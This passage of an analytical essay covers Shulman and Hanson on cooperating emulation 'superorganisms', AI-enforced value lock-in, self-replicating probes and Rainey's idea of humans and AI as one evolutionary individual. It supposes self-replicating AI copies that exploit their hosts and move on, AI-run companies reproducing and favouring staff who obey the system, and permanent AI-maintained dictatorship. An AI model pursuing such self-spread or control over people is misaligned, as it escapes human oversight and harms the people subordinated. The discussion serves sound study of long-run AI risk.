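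Hanson raised a broader version of this objection in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. Copies that adapt to different jobs may be impossible to merge again, and one all-purpose version may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Shared aims don't guarantee coordination either, since people who want the same thing often coordinate badly. He also doubts that a mind's values are a separate component that a group can keep fixed while everything else changes. In nature and in business, loyalty is strongest in small units. The cells of one body cooperate better than the members of a species, and the members of a team cooperate better than the citizens of a nation.

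Hanson thinks property, contracts and trade would provide most of the same benefits more cheaply. For example, a copy could agree before its creation that its life will end when it can't pay for its computing. He concludes that Shulman has shown at most that emulations might form somewhat larger organisations than people do. That seems fair for groups whose members do many kinds of work. It is less convincing for police or inspectors, who need to be reliable more than inventive. Shulman's most interesting proposal concerns these groups.

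Two superorganisms that distrust each other might enforce a treaty against a dangerous technology through joint inspection teams. Each side would supply copies to the teams, which would run inside a program that both sides could examine. Any inspector could independently report a violation in public messages too short to hide a code. Afterwards, the team would return to an earlier saved state and forget any secrets it saw. If such teams worked, superorganisms could combine into the singleton that Bostrom wanted, though Shulman warns that the same methods could maintain a permanent dictatorship.

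### Stopping evolution with exact copies

Such a regime might last longer than a human dictatorship, which can change when the dictator dies and successors with their own ideas take over. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, argue that AI of human ability would remove this source of change. Society could record almost any set of values in detail and build institutions of AI systems that would pursue them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They call this lock-in. *AGI and Lock-In*, the version on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives examples that don't involve a dictator, such as democratic decision-making and a ban on certain weapons. The record could even be a complete mind, which later generations could consult about cases that nobody had foreseen.

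The part of the argument about storage is sound. Suppose the values fit in a file of a billion bits, and each bit has one chance in 100 billion of flipping on any day. A single file would acquire an error about every 100 days. Now keep five copies in different places, compare them daily, and correct each bit by majority vote. An error survives only if the same bit flips in at least three copies on the same day. For the whole file, the chance of this is about

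$$10 \times \left(10^{-11}\right)^3 \times 10^9 = 10^{-23}$$

per day, or four in a trillion over a billion years. The calculation assumes that errors in different copies are independent, so the places have to be far enough apart that no single fire or attack can reach most of them.

However, keeping a file intact isn't enough to keep a society the same. Somebody has to apply the old values to new situations, and if Hanson is right that values don't separate cleanly from the rest of a mind, an institution's values may change as it learns. The institution could compare its decisions with those of the stored minds, which never learn, but those minds would understand less and less of the world they were judging.

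To last, an institution that refuses to change must also have no rival that improves faster. Exact copiers lose to lineages that find useful changes, as long as such changes remain to be found. Competition alone therefore doesn't produce lock-in. One group or stable alliance must first win and then prevent others from starting up. Holden Karnofsky used lock-in to argue that this could be the most important century in history. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he later called it one of the weakest points of his case and described his own treatment of it as hand-wavy.

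### Self-replicating probes

Space would be a hard test for lock-in, because nobody could supervise the copies. Since the 1980s, astronomers have discussed probes that would travel to another star, mine its asteroids and build more probes. Even at a small fraction of the speed of light, they could spread across the galaxy in much less time than it has existed. No one has seen such a probe, and some proposed explanations rely on evolution.

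The astrobiologists Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested in 2005 that copying errors would eventually turn some probes into predators of the others. A probe is a convenient supply of refined metal and finished parts, much as a host in Tierra was a supply of working code. Duncan Forgan modelled this in 2019 with the other equations named after Lotka and Volterra, which describe predators and prey. In their simplest form, the number of prey settles or fluctuates around

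$$N = \frac{m}{ab},$$

where $m$ is the rate at which predators wear out, $a$ is the share of the prey that one predator destroys per year, and $b$ is the number of new predators built from each victim. If a predator lasts 1,000 years on average, destroys a millionth of the prey per year and needs ten victims to build another predator, the number is 10,000. Predators that ate more than this would run out of victims and decline. Forgan likewise found many stable outcomes in which large numbers of prey survive, so predation doesn't readily explain why the sky looks empty.

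Keith Wiley, a computer scientist, argued in 2011 that the mutations needn't happen at all, because designers could use error correction. Calculation supports him for the probes' software. If 100 billion probes each received a damaged copy of their instructions and checked it with a 64-bit checksum, the chance that any probe would accept its copy would be about five in a billion.

A probe also has to build the machinery that does the checking, and no checksum can make a worn drill cut straight. In 2015 the biologist Axel Kowald argued that any probe with parts of limited accuracy would suffer a runaway accumulation of errors, so its descendants would break down before they got far. A simple model shows when that would happen. If $e_n$ is the share of faulty parts in generation $n$, then

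$$e_{n+1} = a + b\,e_n,$$

where $a$ is the share that even a perfect parent gets wrong and $b$ measures how strongly a parent's faults cause more faults in its offspring. With $a = 0.01\%$ and $b = 0.5$, the share never exceeds 0.02%. With $b = 1.5$ it reaches nearly 9% after 15 generations. So a great deal depends on whether probes can measure their parts against something that doesn't wear, such as the wavelength of light from a particular atom, and reject the bad ones. Kowald's conclusion looks too general, since a design that kept $b$ below 1 would escape it.

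Error correction would therefore probably keep accidental mutation very low in well-designed probes, but it would not prevent deliberate changes. A probe capable of settling an unfamiliar planetary system might also be capable of revising its own instructions, and somebody could build a predator on purpose. A message takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so no central authority could react in time. For this reason, Shulman expects a singleton to be feasible only before colonists disperse. Citing Hanson, he warns that selection could then favour colonists that use nearly all the resources they find to travel faster.

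### How separate replicators become one individual

Competition has occasionally ended with the competitors becoming parts of something larger. Genes that once copied themselves separately joined into chromosomes, single cells formed animals, and some insects formed colonies. Biologists call these transitions in individuality. After a transition is complete, the parts can reproduce only as parts of the whole, and selection acts mainly on the whole, as *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* explains. A liver cell, for instance, leaves no descendants after the animal dies, so it gains nothing lasting from dividing faster than its neighbours.

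The two main routes are fraternal transitions, in which relatives stay together, as the cells of an embryo do, and egalitarian ones, in which unrelated partners combine. Plant and animal cells began with two different microbes, one of which became the mitochondria that supply the cell with energy. Shulman's superorganisms would be a fraternal case if they completed the transition, but shared aims wouldn't be enough for that. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* lists some of the mechanisms that align the interests of the parts: the group starts from one or a few founders, it polices cheats, and only some of its members reproduce. A population of agents in which any copy can start its own lineage has none of these mechanisms.

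Natural selection can't improve group reproduction before any exists, so it isn't obvious how groups could begin to reproduce. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, proposes that the surroundings can at first cause groups to reproduce, which he calls ecological scaffolding. For example, microbes in a pond might need to cling to reeds to reach the air at the surface, with a separate mat of cells on each reed. When a mat becomes too heavy and sinks, a cell from another mat settles on the empty reed and founds a new mat that resembles its parent. The mats now vary, reproduce and inherit traits, although the microbes haven't evolved any ability to form groups.

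His colleagues tested the principle with red and green bacteria in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they chose 30 wells and used samples from each to fill two new ones. When they chose at random, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over completely after 35 rounds. When they chose the wells closest to an equal mixture, both colours survived. Selection between groups outweighed selection within them, but only because the researchers kept imposing selection between groups. Rainey expects that bacteria selected this way would eventually evolve their own ways of keeping the balance, and mathematical models support this.

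### Humans and AI as a single individual

Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, ask whether people and AI could go through an egalitarian transition together. In the scenario that the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) summarises, people would provide reproduction and energy, and AI would handle the information. The combination would have to meet Lewontin's conditions as a unit:

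- **Joint reproduction.** A human–AI pair gives rise to new pairs.
- **Joint heredity.** The new pairs resemble their parents in how the two partners work together.
- **Joint variation.** Pairs differ in ways that affect how many new pairs they leave.

Selection could act on people and their AI in combination if families passed on their AI along with their genes, even though the AI itself isn't genetic. Rainey's 2023 paper describes a law that would bring this about by requiring every child to receive a device with the contents of the parents' AI devices. He notes that parents already hand down phones with their apps and data. Families have always handed down tools such as hammers too, but Rainey argues that a person and an AI system could adapt to each other far more quickly, because AI, unlike a hammer, learns from its owner and changes what its owner does next.

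Even complete dependence on AI isn't enough to meet these conditions. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey describes today's large AI systems as "persistence without descent". Companies retrain and update them, and they influence how people live, but a couple that has a child doesn't produce a new AI system descended from its own. Heredity is also missing. Suppose 90% of people use the same assistant. Then about 90% of its users' children will use it, but so will about 90% of other people's children, so knowing what the parents use doesn't help predict what the child will use. When everyone uses the same few models, there is also little variation between pairs for selection to act on.

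Even under Rainey's law, selection on families would be slow. In the earlier example of agents that evade their pursuers, a 10% advantage in offspring took 23 generations to raise a type from a tenth of the population to half. In human families, 23 generations take roughly 600 years. Companies replace their models every few months, so an assistant inherited by a child would be out of date before she could read. This difference in speed is probably the strongest objection to the idea that such a transition is close. Rainey's 2023 claim that it is "imminently realizable" seems true only of the legal rule, which a government could introduce now.

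Self-replicating AI would meet one of the missing conditions, because the AI partner would have descendants of its own. Rainey includes this among his routes and expects conflicts of interest, as between any two species that live together. Much would depend on how the AI spreads. Mitochondria pass almost only from mother to child, so they do well only if the family does. An agent that can copy itself to any suitable machine does not depend on one household in this way, and selection could favour copies that exploit their hosts and move on.

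Businesses may be better candidates than families. They vary and compete but rarely produce offspring. Rainey suggests that this could change if a company's routines, knowledge and decision-making were all in an AI system that could start a similar company elsewhere and recruit staff for it. Such companies could reproduce many times in a human generation. Selection would then favour the companies that copied themselves most reliably, and these would tend to hire and keep people who follow the system's instructions.

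Rainey warns that the founders of a partnership don't necessarily end up in charge of it. The ancestors of mitochondria were once independent bacteria, but they lost most of their genes and came under the control of the cell's nucleus. People could similarly become essential but subordinate, even though they built the AI. His co-author Michael Hochberg is less worried, saying in the Max Planck release that such a change would be neither anomalous "nor necessarily threatening", since earlier losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of life. But the stability of the whole doesn't ensure that its parts live well. The whole might not have a mind of its own either, since a human–AI pair could reproduce as a unit and still need further organisation before it could think as one (Shi 2026, *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*).
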